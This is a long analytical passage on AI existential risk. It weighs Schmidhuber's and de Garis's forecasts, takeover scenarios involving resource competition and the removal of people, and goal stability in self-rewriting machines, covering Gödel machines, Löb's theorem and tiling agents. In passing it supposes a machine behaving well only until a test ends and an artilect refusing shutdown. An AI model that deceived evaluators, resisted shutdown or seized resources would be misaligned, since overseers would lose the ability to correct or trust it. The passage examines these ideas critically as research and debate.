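Schmidhuber made his fullest case for peaceful coexistence in March 2015, when he spent several days answering questions on Reddit. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* reproduces many of the replies. He asked why advanced robots should care much about "our puny territory on the surface of planet number 3". People live in a thin film around one planet, he wrote, and its oxygen makes many robots rust. He added that Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, that the asteroid belt has material for countless robot factories that copy themselves, and that robot minds could travel by radio from a sender to a receiver.

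Schmidhuber told Oltermann that the machines would colonize the Milky Way in a couple of million years. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so they would have to advance at about 5 percent of the speed of light on average, counting the time they spend building new factories. In an undated talk, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's*, he said they would also colonize the rest of the visible universe, and he compared the change to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago.

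Schmidhuber is right that most resources lie beyond Earth. The figure for sunlight even slightly overstates Earth's share, which is about one part in two billion. But the machines will start out on Earth, and their first factories and rockets will need metal, land and electricity that people need too. Earth also contains over 2,000 times as much matter as the asteroid belt, although gravity makes it hard to lift. Distance can protect people only after the machines have left, and Schmidhuber doesn't explain what would protect people before then.

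Some machines may also stay on Earth. Africa did not empty when people spread out of it, and some machines could likewise keep expanding on Earth while others settle the asteroid belt. Machines in space could also do harm. Schmidhuber imagines heat-resistant robots that work much closer to the sun than people can. If they built enough solar collectors there, they could block sunlight from reaching Earth. They would give up almost nothing by leaving a gap for Earth, but they would still need a reason to do so.

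### The comparison with ants

Schmidhuber's other argument is that people are mostly interested in those they can compete or cooperate with. Politicians pay attention to other politicians, and goats to other goats, so he expects very intelligent machines to pay attention mostly to one another. He repeated the point to the consulting firm BCG in 2017, in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that people are far smarter than ants but haven't killed them off, and estimated that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people.

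On Reddit he allowed one exception, for the few ants "that invade our homes". That exception is the main weakness of the comparison, because humans are more like those ants than like ants in the forest. People kill ants without hating them, and mostly without thinking about them, when the two want the same space. Ants as a group survive because they are small and can live in many places that people don't use. Humans, however, farm a large part of the planet's usable land, consume a great deal of energy, and could try to switch the machines off or build rivals to them.

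Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, had described the danger in similar terms in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). He thought a machine indifferent to people was more likely to kill them than a malicious one, since almost any goal could use resources that people now use. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because bacteria get in the way of our plans. Connor Leahy, a German AI researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence, returned to the comparison with ants in a 2026 conversation. In his example, as Stino reports it in *Wenn die Maschine sich selbst verbessert*, a construction company flattens an anthill because it needs a parking lot. Neither man mentions Schmidhuber, but both conclude, unlike him, that the indifference he predicts would endanger people.

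Schmidhuber's partial answer, which he gave on Reddit, is that the greatest threat to people will always come from other people, because similar beings have similar goals and therefore come into conflict. Similar goals do often cause conflict, but beings with different goals can also compete for the same resource, as a logger and a woodpecker do for a tree. And if similarity does cause conflict, the machines would have the most reason to fight one another, and people could die in a war they had no part in.

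### What he has said about the risk

In a 2011 email interview, posted online as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber was asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. He joked, "Low for the next few months." He also thought it highly probable that within the next few decades a machine of human level or below would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days, partly because some of his group's own work seemed "almost there". His answer about extinction therefore did not cover the period in which he expected this change.

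He also quoted one of his papers, which states that all attempts to ensure there will be "only provably friendly AIs seem doomed". Once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, many users will give their copies many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply and dominate. The survivors will define good values in hindsight, since only survivors can promote theirs.

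This passage fits poorly with the optimism he expressed four years later. Competition of this kind favors machines that gather resources quickly and defend them well. A machine that ignored Earth's resources out of indifference could fall behind one that took them. Schmidhuber would need to show that the most successful competitors would still consider Earth's resources not worth the effort of taking.

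One reader of the 2011 interview pointed out that if a machine can become massively superhuman within days, the first to do so might take control before it had any rivals, and the society of competing machines would never form. Another reader replied that the world is large and that a machine without physical means could run into practical obstacles. Schmidhuber's picture of machines occupied with one another depends on the second reader being right.

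In 2015, a third reader on Reddit quoted the passage about friendly AIs and asked Schmidhuber why he had not concluded that nobody should publish such a recipe. Schmidhuber did not withdraw the passage, but asked whether it would be better for "some single guy" to have the recipe or for everyone to have it. He then pointed to his optimistic reply about robots in space. In that reply he had already conceded that "there is no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" that pursue their own goals, and he hoped there would not be too many conflicts.

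In later interviews, Schmidhuber compared AI with older weapons. He told SRF that a cheap drone could already follow a particular person and drop rat poison into their tea at a picnic, but that a nuclear weapon was far more terrible. In 2023 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* asked him about prominent researchers' warnings of a risk of extinction. He replied in the interview, *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos*, that people should fear hydrogen bombs much more, which could wipe out civilization within two hours without any AI. He called today's AI "more than harmless" by comparison and said that some of those giving the warnings were probably just looking for attention.

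The comparison with hydrogen bombs was reasonable for the AI of 2023, but warnings of extinction are mainly about later systems, including the kind Schmidhuber has spent his career trying to build. A hydrogen bomb has no goals and people decide whether to use it, but by his own account, people will not be able to keep making that decision for machines much smarter than themselves. The motive of some of the researchers also does not affect whether the warning is correct.

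### Where other researchers disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, draws the opposite lesson from a similar forecast. In October 2026, he said that people were finished unless developers made machines that "really care about us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). He means something like a mother's concern for her child, which might last even if the machines could change their own programs. Nobody has a reliable way to build this into a machine, but Hinton wants machines to have a positive reason to spare people, which Schmidhuber's argument does not provide.

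Yoshua Bengio, another leading figure in neural networks, comes closer to Schmidhuber's premises. In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he warns that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether people's or the AI's own. Schmidhuber had also predicted that users would give machines goals that conflict with human ones. Bengio concludes that companies should stop developing ever more capable systems, whereas Schmidhuber regards the development as unstoppable.

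Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's former student, also rejects the fear of extinction, but for a reason Schmidhuber can't accept. In *KI-Forscher Hochreiter* (2026), an interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*, he argues that AI does only what people have taught it and has no will of its own. Schmidhuber told SRF that learning machines had been setting their own goals for more than three decades. If Hochreiter is right, the danger lies in what people do with the machines, and there is no need to ask what goals the machines would have, whereas Schmidhuber's reassurance has to hold even for machines that nobody directs.

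### De Garis's version of the same forecast

De Garis had described a similar future in his 1990 essay. He pointed out that artilects would have "some trillion trillion other stars to choose from", and he found it "more credible" that they would leave Earth than that they would stay. He suggested that they might search for other ultraintelligent beings, which resembles Schmidhuber's claim that machines will seek out their own kind.

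De Garis also gave a reason for the migration. He expected artilects to improve themselves by experiment, and each experiment could create a new machine that need never die and would use up scarce resources. The artilects could limit their experiments, but then their evolution would stagnate. They could replace old machines with new ones, but an old machine might refuse to be shut down. They could also let their population grow and move into space.

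De Garis wrote that the same shortage of materials on Earth could turn artilects against people first. If they no longer felt any sympathy for people, they might decide to reduce the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species. Building them on a distant planet might not help, since they could come back and overcome any defenses. De Garis, too, thought the machines would probably leave, but he did not think this settled whether it was safe to build them.

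Neither man estimated how likely harm was. De Garis described ways things could go wrong without showing that any of them was likely, but a serious possibility is enough to support his argument that people should decide beforehand whether to allow artilects. Schmidhuber has the harder case to make because he offers reassurance about machines that he admits nobody could control for long. He needs to show that harm is unlikely, and his arguments about space and ants don't do that.

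Schmidhuber told SRF that human-dominated history would probably end, and that this was "not bad" but the natural course of the world. He said that nobody wanted to replace people, and that one could find beauty in humanity helping something greater take charge. De Garis, a self-described Cosmist, felt the same attraction, but he also asked what would happen to people who did not want to make way.

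## De Garis's case that evolved machines could not be kept under control

In an essay written in May 1989, de Garis accepted that people would build machines that show real intelligence and still obey every order, but he warned about machines smart enough to modify themselves and to search for new structures and behaviors. He called such a machine a "Darwinian artilect" because it would try out changes to itself and keep the ones that worked. He thought it naive to expect this kind of machine to remain docile, as Good had required of the first ultraintelligent machine.

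### The Darwinian artilect

De Garis's argument begins with hardware. Genes fix the layout of a human brain, whereas an artilect could add any number of components. An artilect's signals would also travel about a million times faster than the brain's, which move at hundreds of meters per second. A smarter machine would redesign itself better and sooner, so de Garis expected a point beyond which people would seem to artilects as mice seem to people.

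People could not supervise this process. He thought they were not intelligent enough to understand the consequences of a change to the artilect's brain, so they could not judge the change and could only watch how the machine behaved afterward. He argued that human moral attitudes are physical and chemical states of a brain shaped by evolution, and that an artilect's attitudes would likewise depend on its "moral circuits". Its experiments might change these circuits too, and he feared that it would then remove people to save resources.

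De Garis did not trust an initial code of conduct to control evolved machines. The best-known example of such a code comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two duties. De Garis thought such laws unsuitable for machines that make random changes to themselves, since a change could affect the laws as well.

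This danger is much smaller if the machine can reliably test its changes. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the changes an artilect keeps would damage its code of conduct, and that nothing repairs the damage. The code then has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 changes, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. But if the machine tests every change and catches all but one in 10,000 of the harmful ones, the code has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving 100,000 changes. De Garis's conclusion therefore requires that no reliable test exists. He argued that a machine has no higher standard by which to judge changes to its own highest-level structures, which is a reason to doubt that such a test could exist.

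De Garis's definition is also a problem. He wrote that machines built to obey "are not artilects" in his sense. If artilects are disobedient by definition, it is trivially true that nobody can keep one obedient. The real question is whether people could build machines much smarter than themselves that never experiment on themselves, or do so only with permission. His essay argues, mainly on political grounds, that development would not stop in time, because armies would fear that the other side was building smarter robot soldiers. That is a good reason to expect smarter machines, but generals would also want those machines to obey.

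### Why brains would have to be evolved

In the 1989 essay, artilects evolve themselves, but de Garis did not yet claim that people would have to evolve the first ones. He made that claim in his 2001 draft. The human brain has about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) synapses, the connections between neurons. He thought no engineer could work out how to connect so many parts to produce a desired behavior, so builders would have to rely on random variation and selection, as he had done with his walking legs. He called this method evolutionary engineering.

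Because the method needs only a score, it can produce systems more complicated than anything a person could design, an advantage de Garis called "complexity independence". But the engineer doesn't understand the resulting system, as de Garis knew from his own networks. He wrote that someone with enough patience might trace how a single network works, but that the explanation would not help anyone design the next one. He expected that even the artilects would not understand their own workings.

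A high score also guarantees little about behavior outside the tests. Suppose an engineer evolves a network to report whether a line is moving up or down a grid of sensors. If every rising line in the tests starts at the bottom edge, a network that only checks which edge lights up first will get a perfect score. It will fail when a line starts in the middle. The engineer can find this mistake by testing such a line, but a machine with thousands of behaviors will meet more situations than anyone can test.

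De Garis expected defenders of artilects to propose testing them in the factory before releasing them. Opponents would answer that the tests could be dangerous, because a machine at or above human level might suddenly become far more intelligent during testing. Factory tests also cannot cover what household robots learn after they are sold.

Still, people control many things they cannot predict in detail. Early dog breeders did not know how a wolf's brain works, but they got tamer animals by choosing tame parents. Evolutionary engineers could likewise give higher scores to friendlier machines. The comparison fails once the machines are smarter than the engineers, because a machine that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over. De Garis's argument is much stronger for machines above human intelligence than for the ones he was building, because a network that only moves the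 legs of a figure on a screen can't hurt anyone, however little its builder understands it.

De Garis's claim that builders would have to rely on evolution has not held up well. Today's language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and developers train them mainly by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors and then adjusts all the weights together, whereas a genetic algorithm tries random changes. But de Garis was right that builders would end up with networks they did not understand. Nobody chooses the weights one by one in gradient descent either, and developers still cannot reliably predict a model's behavior by reading them.

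### The computing capacity of an artilect

De Garis based his claim that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times above the human level on a short calculation. In his 2008 paper, he multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection carries at most 10 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶ bit operations per second. He then imagined a hand-held device with about 10²⁴ atoms, each of which stores one bit and can switch in a femtosecond. Each atom could switch 10¹⁵ times a second, so the device would perform 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ operations per second. The paper gives roughly 10⁴⁰, ten times too high, although he had the correct figure in 2001.

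| | Parts | Operations per second for each part | Total per second | Compared with one brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held device | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ (10⁴⁰ in the 2008 paper) | 10²³ |
| Asteroid, 2008 paper | 10³⁷ atoms (implied by the total) | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid, 2001 draft | 10⁴⁰ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |

Even with the lower figure, the hand-held device would perform over ten trillion times as many operations per second as all living human brains together. The two asteroid figures differ because they are for asteroids of different sizes. A rocky asteroid with 10³⁷ atoms would be about 600 meters across, and one with 10⁴⁰ atoms about 6 kilometers. In 2001 de Garis also considered an artilect of 10⁵⁰ atoms, made from material in the asteroid belt. That many atoms of rock would weigh about half as much as Earth,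 over a thousand times more than the whole belt.

Heat is a serious obstacle. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A device that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, over fifteen times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. De Garis knew that such a device would explode, so he proposed building it from reversible circuits, which do not erase information. An ordinary AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so the output does not always reveal what the inputs were. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs.

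Reversible circuits can in principle compute with almost no heat, but real circuits waste some energy on every operation, and usually more when they switch faster. If the hand-held device wasted only a millionth of Landauer's minimum on each operation, it would still give off 3 trillion watts of heat, roughly as much power as the whole world uses in electricity. De Garis described reversible circuits as heatless and set no limit on their size, so he left out what may be the hardest engineering problem.

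His date for storing one bit per atom has also passed. In 2017 researchers at IBM stored single bits on individual holmium atoms, but they used only two atoms, kept within a few degrees of absolute zero on a surface made of many other atoms that stored nothing. The largest microSD cards on sale in 2020 held one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. About 1,200 of them take up as much space as an apple and hold about 10¹⁶ bits, 100 million times fewer than he predicted.

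Closing that gap would take about 27 doublings, or 27 to 54 years at the rate de Garis assumed of one doubling every year or two. That delay alone does not rule out artilects late in this century, but chips no longer improve that quickly. Speed is a problem too, since processors have run at a few billion cycles per second since the mid-2000s and his calculation requires a million billion per second.

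### Why speed is not intelligence

Even if all these figures were right, they would show only how much a machine computes. In de Garis's walking experiment, the random networks at the start and the best network at the end are the same size and perform the same number of operations per second, but only the best one walks well. De Garis accepted the general point in 2008, when he wrote that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent by human standards.

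Speed matters a great deal once a machine has the right program. De Garis calculated that an artilect no smarter than a person, but a million times faster, could finish a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. This is correct for the thinking involved, assuming 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. But a doctorate in biology also involves waiting for cells to grow, which a faster brain does not speed up.

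De Garis expected neuroscience to supply the missing principles. Robots the size of molecules would explore the brain, and scientists would examine complete copies of brains inside computers. He hoped this would lead to an "intelligence theory" that could explain why Einstein was smarter than most people and why people are smarter than apes. Engineers could then extend the features that make the difference. The British physicist Penrose had argued that a conscious, intelligent machine would need more than computing power. De Garis accepted that this might be true, but he still expected science to copy nature's way of building a brain.

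Human brains prove that matter can be intelligent at the human level, but not that anything could be 10²³ times as intelligent, and nobody has a scale of intelligence on which that number has a clear meaning. De Garis's answer also weakens his argument about unpredictability, because engineers with a theory of how to design an intelligent machine should be better able to predict what it would do. He could reply that the theory would give only general principles and that evolution would have to fill in the details. In that case, how much people could predict would depend on how much the theory covered, which nobody could know in advance.

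### What Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs would argue

The Cosmist argument that de Garis found strongest starts from the size of the universe. A person lives for about 80 years on a planet orbiting one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. People can take little part in anything on that scale, but immortal artilects could. He illustrated what was at stake with a story about a powerful visitor who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters all bacteria so that they can never evolve into larger creatures. People, including Beethoven, never exist. Larger creatures were bad for the bacteria they ate, but he thought their absence would have been a tragedy, and he felt the same about a future without artilects.

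The story leaves out that people, unlike bacteria, have plans for their future and can object to what replaces them. Size is also a poor measure of importance, because by that measure even an artilect as large as an asteroid would be negligible beside a galaxy.

Cosmism appealed to de Garis as a religion for scientists. He considered traditional religions superstition, but he felt the longing behind them. He could believe in an artilect as a god he might help build. He also thought curiosity is in our genes, and that people in a peaceful and prosperous world would get bored without a great common goal.

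His last two Cosmist arguments are about money and weapons. Once most homes have useful robots, millions of people will depend on the industry for a living, and the heads of its companies will defend their life's work. The United States and China will each fear that the other is building better robot soldiers, and if the public objects, the two governments will carry on in secret. De Garis acknowledged that these forces would operate whether or not anyone argued for them, so they are reasons to think that artilects would be hard to stop, not that building them would be good.

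The main Terran argument is that people should not take even a small risk of extinction. Cosmists would ask how small a risk would be acceptable. Terrans would answer that nobody can calculate the risk, because nobody can work out an evolved machine's attitudes from its structure. They would add that the only way to make the risk zero is never to build artilects. People do not usually demand zero risk from a technology, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average.

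De Garis also gave the Terrans two arguments that do not require artilects to be hostile. The first is that if billions of people fear the machines, their lives are worse even if the fear is unfounded. But such fear can fade with experience, as it has with many other inventions. The second is that Cosmists would be risking other people's lives without their consent. This is harder to answer because it applies even if Cosmists are right about how valuable artilects would be. De Garis expected that the Terrans would eventually see killing Cosmists as self-defense.

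De Garis wrote that some Cyborgs also hope to prevent the conflict, since nobody would be left to fight if everyone became an artilect. He thought this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, and he expected many people to refuse. Those who refused would fear Cyborgs as much as artilects, and perhaps more, because a Cyborg could look like an ordinary person.

De Garis doubted that much of a person would survive the addition of artilect material to the brain. By his figures, a cubic millimeter of the material could perform about 10²⁰ times as many operations as the brain around it. He imagined a mother who has a grain of it put into her baby's brain. Human thoughts would use only a tiny fraction of the material's capacity, and he concluded that she would in effect have killed her baby. But the figures do not establish this. A phone can do arithmetic far faster than its owner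 without changing who the owner is. The child's survival as a person would depend on whether the added material had goals of its own and took over the child's decisions, which can't be determined from its speed alone.

### His own divided position

De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. For about ten years he presented both cases without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting humanity to make a choice that he avoided. He then sided with the Cosmists. He admitted choosing the names to favor them, because "Terran" suggests a person who cares only about Earth. But he also had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had seen how genocide affects a family for decades afterward.

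De Garis nevertheless continued to build artificial brains. He argued that machines near the human level were still decades away, and that in the meantime robots could do boring and dangerous work. He thought people should debate the question early and be ready to decide once the machines became really smart. This plan conflicts with his own prediction that the industry would be almost impossible to stop once it was large. If so, the best time to stop it was while it was small, but he thought brain builders should carry on during those years.

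### His record as a brain builder

De Garis hoped that his reputation as a brain builder would make people take his warning seriously. Most of it came from the CAM-Brain project, which he started in Kyoto in 1993. By then he had evolved about a dozen networks, or modules, for his simulated creature Lizzy. Each new module slowed his computer further, so he wanted to evolve networks directly in electronic circuits.

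CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change color at each tick of a clock, depending on their own color and those of their neighbors. De Garis wrote rules that made trails of colored cells grow through the grid, turn and branch, like the fibers of nerve cells. When the trails stopped growing, signals ran along them and the computer scored the output. A genetic algorithm then varied the growth instructions. The two-dimensional version took about a year and 11,000 rules, and a three-dimensional version took another two years and about 60,000 rules. Gers then replaced these rules with his simpler model, which an American engineer, Michael Korkin, built into chips that a string of bits can rewire.

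According to de Garis, the finished CAM-Brain Machine cost $500,000 and did the work of about 10,000 personal computers. It could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in a few seconds and had enough memory for 64,000 modules, or roughly 64 million neurons. He gave its exact capacity as 75 million neurons.

However, de Garis had promised a brain of a billion neurons by 2001, and the 75 million was only the machine's maximum capacity. Untested chips and a shortage of staff had delayed proper experiments until the middle of 2000. In early 2001, his group was still evolving one module at a time, such as one that could detect whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules did not evolve as planned, and others did not evolve at all. He called evolutionary engineering a "black art" with no theory to guide it, and admitted that he still had no artificial brain to show.

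At five seconds per module, the CAM-Brain Machine could have evolved all 64,000 in less than four days. The main problem, which a faster machine would not have solved, was that people had to define each module's task, decide how to score it, and then connect the modules by hand. One engineer defining ten tasks every working day would have needed about 25 years to define them all. Nobody knew, also, whether thousands of modules that worked separately would work together.

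*LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (2025), a preprint about improving AI through its interaction with many users, gives a favorable outside view of CAM-Brain. It ranks CAM-Brain among the earliest and most ambitious attempts to replicate biological intelligence with cellular automata, and describes a plan for thousands of "virtual engineers" to design modules in parallel. It also mentions the severe limits of the hardware at the time. The praise is for the idea, in a short historical passage that does not evaluate how well the modules performed.

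In 2008 de Garis announced the China-Brain Project, a four-year plan to build a brain in China from 15,000 evolved modules, less than a quarter of the number that the CAM-Brain Machine could hold. The budget was 3 million yuan, or 200 yuan (about $30) per module. He retired in 2010, about halfway through the plan.

De Garis reported that the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer could not decide whether to consider him a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". De Garis argued that his warning did not depend on his success as an engineer, since others would build artificial brains if he failed. That is true of the warning as a whole, but his record counts against his claim that evolution was the only practical way to build a brain, because evolution did not reliably give him even single modules. His record is better evidence for his claim that builders would not understand what they had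 evolved, because he already found it impractical to work out how modules of only about 1,000 neurons functioned.

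## Can a machine that rewrites itself keep its goals?

In his 1990 essay, de Garis pointed out that every machine has "givens" at the top of its design, structures that control everything else and have nothing above them to judge them. If an artilect changed one of them, he asked, "how can it judge the quality of the change?" In biology, sex, mutation and death all changed the basic design of living things, and the only test was whether they helped life survive. De Garis thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no other measure either. But he noted that survival can sort machines only if some of them die, and artilects might be immortal.

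Schmidhuber wrote that a Gödel machine may change its utility function and even its target theorem, but only if the new versions are "provably better according to the *old* ones". An earlier version of the machine evaluates these changes, so the machine needs no higher part to do it.

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of cups it washes, and it expects to wash 1,000 more. It considers rewriting its utility function to give one point for every second it stands still. After the rewrite, it would stand still for its remaining 100,000 seconds and score 100,000 points. But the robot uses its current function to decide, and by that function the rewrite is worth 0 cups and carrying on is worth 1,000, so it rejects the rewrite.

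De Garis's question therefore has an answer, at least for a machine with an explicit utility function. The first utility function is still a "given" in his sense, since only the designers judged it. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same. If somebody credibly offered to have 2,000 cups washed if the robot adopted the goal of standing still, accepting would score higher than refusing under the old function. The robot would then judge later rewrites by the new function.

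### When a rational agent keeps its utility function

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can change its own goals will leave them alone. They compared three ways of scoring a possible future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each part of the future by the utility function it will have by then. The cup robot would choose to stand still, because 100,000 is more than 1,000.
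- An ignorant agent leaves the effects of self-modification out of its predictions. It might change its goal by accident, since it does not foresee that it would then behave differently.
- A realistic agent predicts how a change would alter its later behavior, and scores the result by its present utility function.

They proved that a realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behavior as good as before, judged by its original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to what its program contains. The second assumption rules out deals like the one offered to the cup robot.

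Schmidhuber's machine is of the realistic kind, because its axioms describe what a rewrite would do and it scores the outcome with its present utility function. But it does not plan perfectly, because it can act only on what it manages to prove. To approve a successor that will keep proving things and rewriting itself, it has to prove something about the successor's future proofs.

### Löb's theorem

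Löb's theorem, which the German mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to axiom systems that include ordinary arithmetic. For example, if such a system can prove the statement "if this system proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even", it can also prove that 7 is even. The statement in quotation marks seems to express only that the system is reliable.

The argument uses Gödel's coding to construct a sentence S that amounts to "if this system proves S, then 7 is even". It then goes as follows:

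1. Suppose the system proves S. It can then also prove that it proves S, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. Putting the two together, it proves that 7 is even.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if the system proves S, then the system proves that 7 is even".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if the system proves that 7 is even, then 7 is even". Together these give "if the system proves S, then 7 is even".
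4. That is S, so the system has now proved S.
5. By step 1, it also proves that 7 is even.

For any statement P, □P means "the system proves P". By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. The system can therefore prove that P is true if it has a proof of P only when it can already prove P. If it proved □P → P for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including the false ones.

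### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines machines that build their own successors. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward design for such an agent.

A robot might be built to take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe. Before building a faster robot with the same rule and axioms, it would have to prove that doing so is safe. From the plans, it can prove that the new robot will act only after proving the action safe. To conclude that those actions will in fact be safe, it also needs the statement "if these axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It can't do that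 for everything a faster robot might think of, so it cannot approve a robot that follows its own rule.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the problem in a design close to Schmidhuber's. Their machine has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof is valid, the machine follows the suggestion. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this machine does at least as well as its fallback.

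Now suppose the suggestion is to turn the machine into a new version of the same design, and that the old fallback is worth 0.55. After the rewrite, there is a 10 percent chance that something interferes with the machine's internal workings, giving a utility of 0.2. Otherwise, the new version's fallback gives 0.6. The new fallback is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56, which would justify the rewrite if the new version only ever used its fallback. But the new version will also follow suggestions that come with proofs. The old version has to show that these are no worse than the new fallback, and it cannot use the argument that convinced people, because that argument relies on the premise that whatever the system proves is true.

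Adding this reliance as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe a machine whose only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each moment, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. If it trusts such proofs, it can prove that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, and the machine never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

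The argument shows only that waiting is no worse than pressing, so it fits a relaxed target theorem that Schmidhuber also described, under which the machine accepts any change that provably does not make things worse. His strict version, which requires an improvement, would not prevent the error, since an inconsistent system can also prove that waiting is better. A machine without the extra axiom cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake in this case, and any repair must still prevent it.

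### Which rewrites the obstacle affects

None of this refutes the Global Optimality Theorem, which concerns what follows once a machine has proved a target theorem. But that proof has to cover all the later changes that a rewrite leads to, and the Löbian obstacle makes such a proof hard to find. A machine that can't prove a rewrite useful doesn't make it, so the obstacle limits self-improvement without endangering the machine's goal.

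How much it suffers depends on the kind of rewrite:

| Rewrite | What the machine must establish about later proofs | Does the obstacle apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the proof searcher and press a lever | Nothing, if an axiom limits what further searching could have gained | No |
| Speed up the lever routine and leave the searcher's work and timing alone | Only that the later rewrites would be the same either way | No |
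| Switch to a searcher with weaker axioms | That whatever the weaker system proves is true | Not if the present system is strong enough to prove this |
| Speed up the searcher and keep the axioms | That reaching later rewrites sooner is an advantage | Yes |
| Install a searcher that finds different proofs from the same axioms | That the rewrites it will find are improvements | Yes |
| Switch to stronger axioms | That whatever the stronger system proves is true | Yes |

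Schmidhuber gave speeding up the searcher as an example of a rewrite that should be easy to justify. But a faster searcher also makes its later rewrites sooner. This helps only if those rewrites are improvements, which the machine cannot prove in general. It could avoid the problem by keeping the searcher on its old schedule and spending the saved time on the lever, but this would increase its reward without speeding up its self-improvement.

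A Gödel machine has another difficulty because it compares each rewrite with continuing its own search. Fallenstein and Soares's machine becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback is to keep choosing actions by suggestion and proof. They warn that any target theorem will then be very difficult to prove. The proof has to show that the rewrite is better than whatever the machine's future proofs would lead to, and the machine has little information about those proofs.

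A machine with a known lifetime could in principle overcome this obstacle with enough computation. Its successor can find proofs only up to a certain length, so the machine could check them all beforehand, although this would take far longer than its lifetime. Logicians know shorter proofs of such limited guarantees, but these also grow with the length of the proofs they cover.

Designers could also give up the machine's ability to rewrite every part of itself. They could put the axioms, the utility function and the proof checker in memory that no rewrite can change, and let the machine replace its searcher without proving that the new one is better. A bad searcher would waste time, but every other rewrite would still need a proof that the checker accepts, so the goal would stay in place.

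The obstacle matters when a machine has to rely on the conclusions of another machine that reasons at least as well as it does. Engineers already prove useful facts about programs, but most of those programs do not act on proofs of their own. An engineer who verifies a pacemaker's software needs to show what it does to the heart, not that every theorem it might prove is true.

### Repairs

The simplest repair gives each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the machine has reached T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Designers could start with T₁₀₀₀, but they would still be choosing the number of rewrites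 in advance, and each new version could prove less than the one before.

Fallenstein and Soares found another approach more promising. Logicians can construct an endless sequence of axiom systems in which each one proves that the next can be trusted, so a machine can justify rewrites indefinitely. The guarantee covers only claims that a computer could refute with a finite check if they were false. One such claim is that, for every number n, the AI does not destroy the world in its first n steps. If this is false in a computable world, a computer can refute it by simulating the world for enough steps.

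A claim about total utility can take this form if future rewards count for less and less. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, and that it counts in full at step 0 and half as much with each later step. All the rewards after step 10 then add up to at most 1/1,024. The claim that a new plan is at least as good as an old one can then be written as a claim about every pair of cutoffs, one for each plan. It says that the new plan's rewards up to its cutoff, plus the most that its later rewards could add, are at least as large as the old plan's rewards up to its cutoff. A computer can check any single pair.

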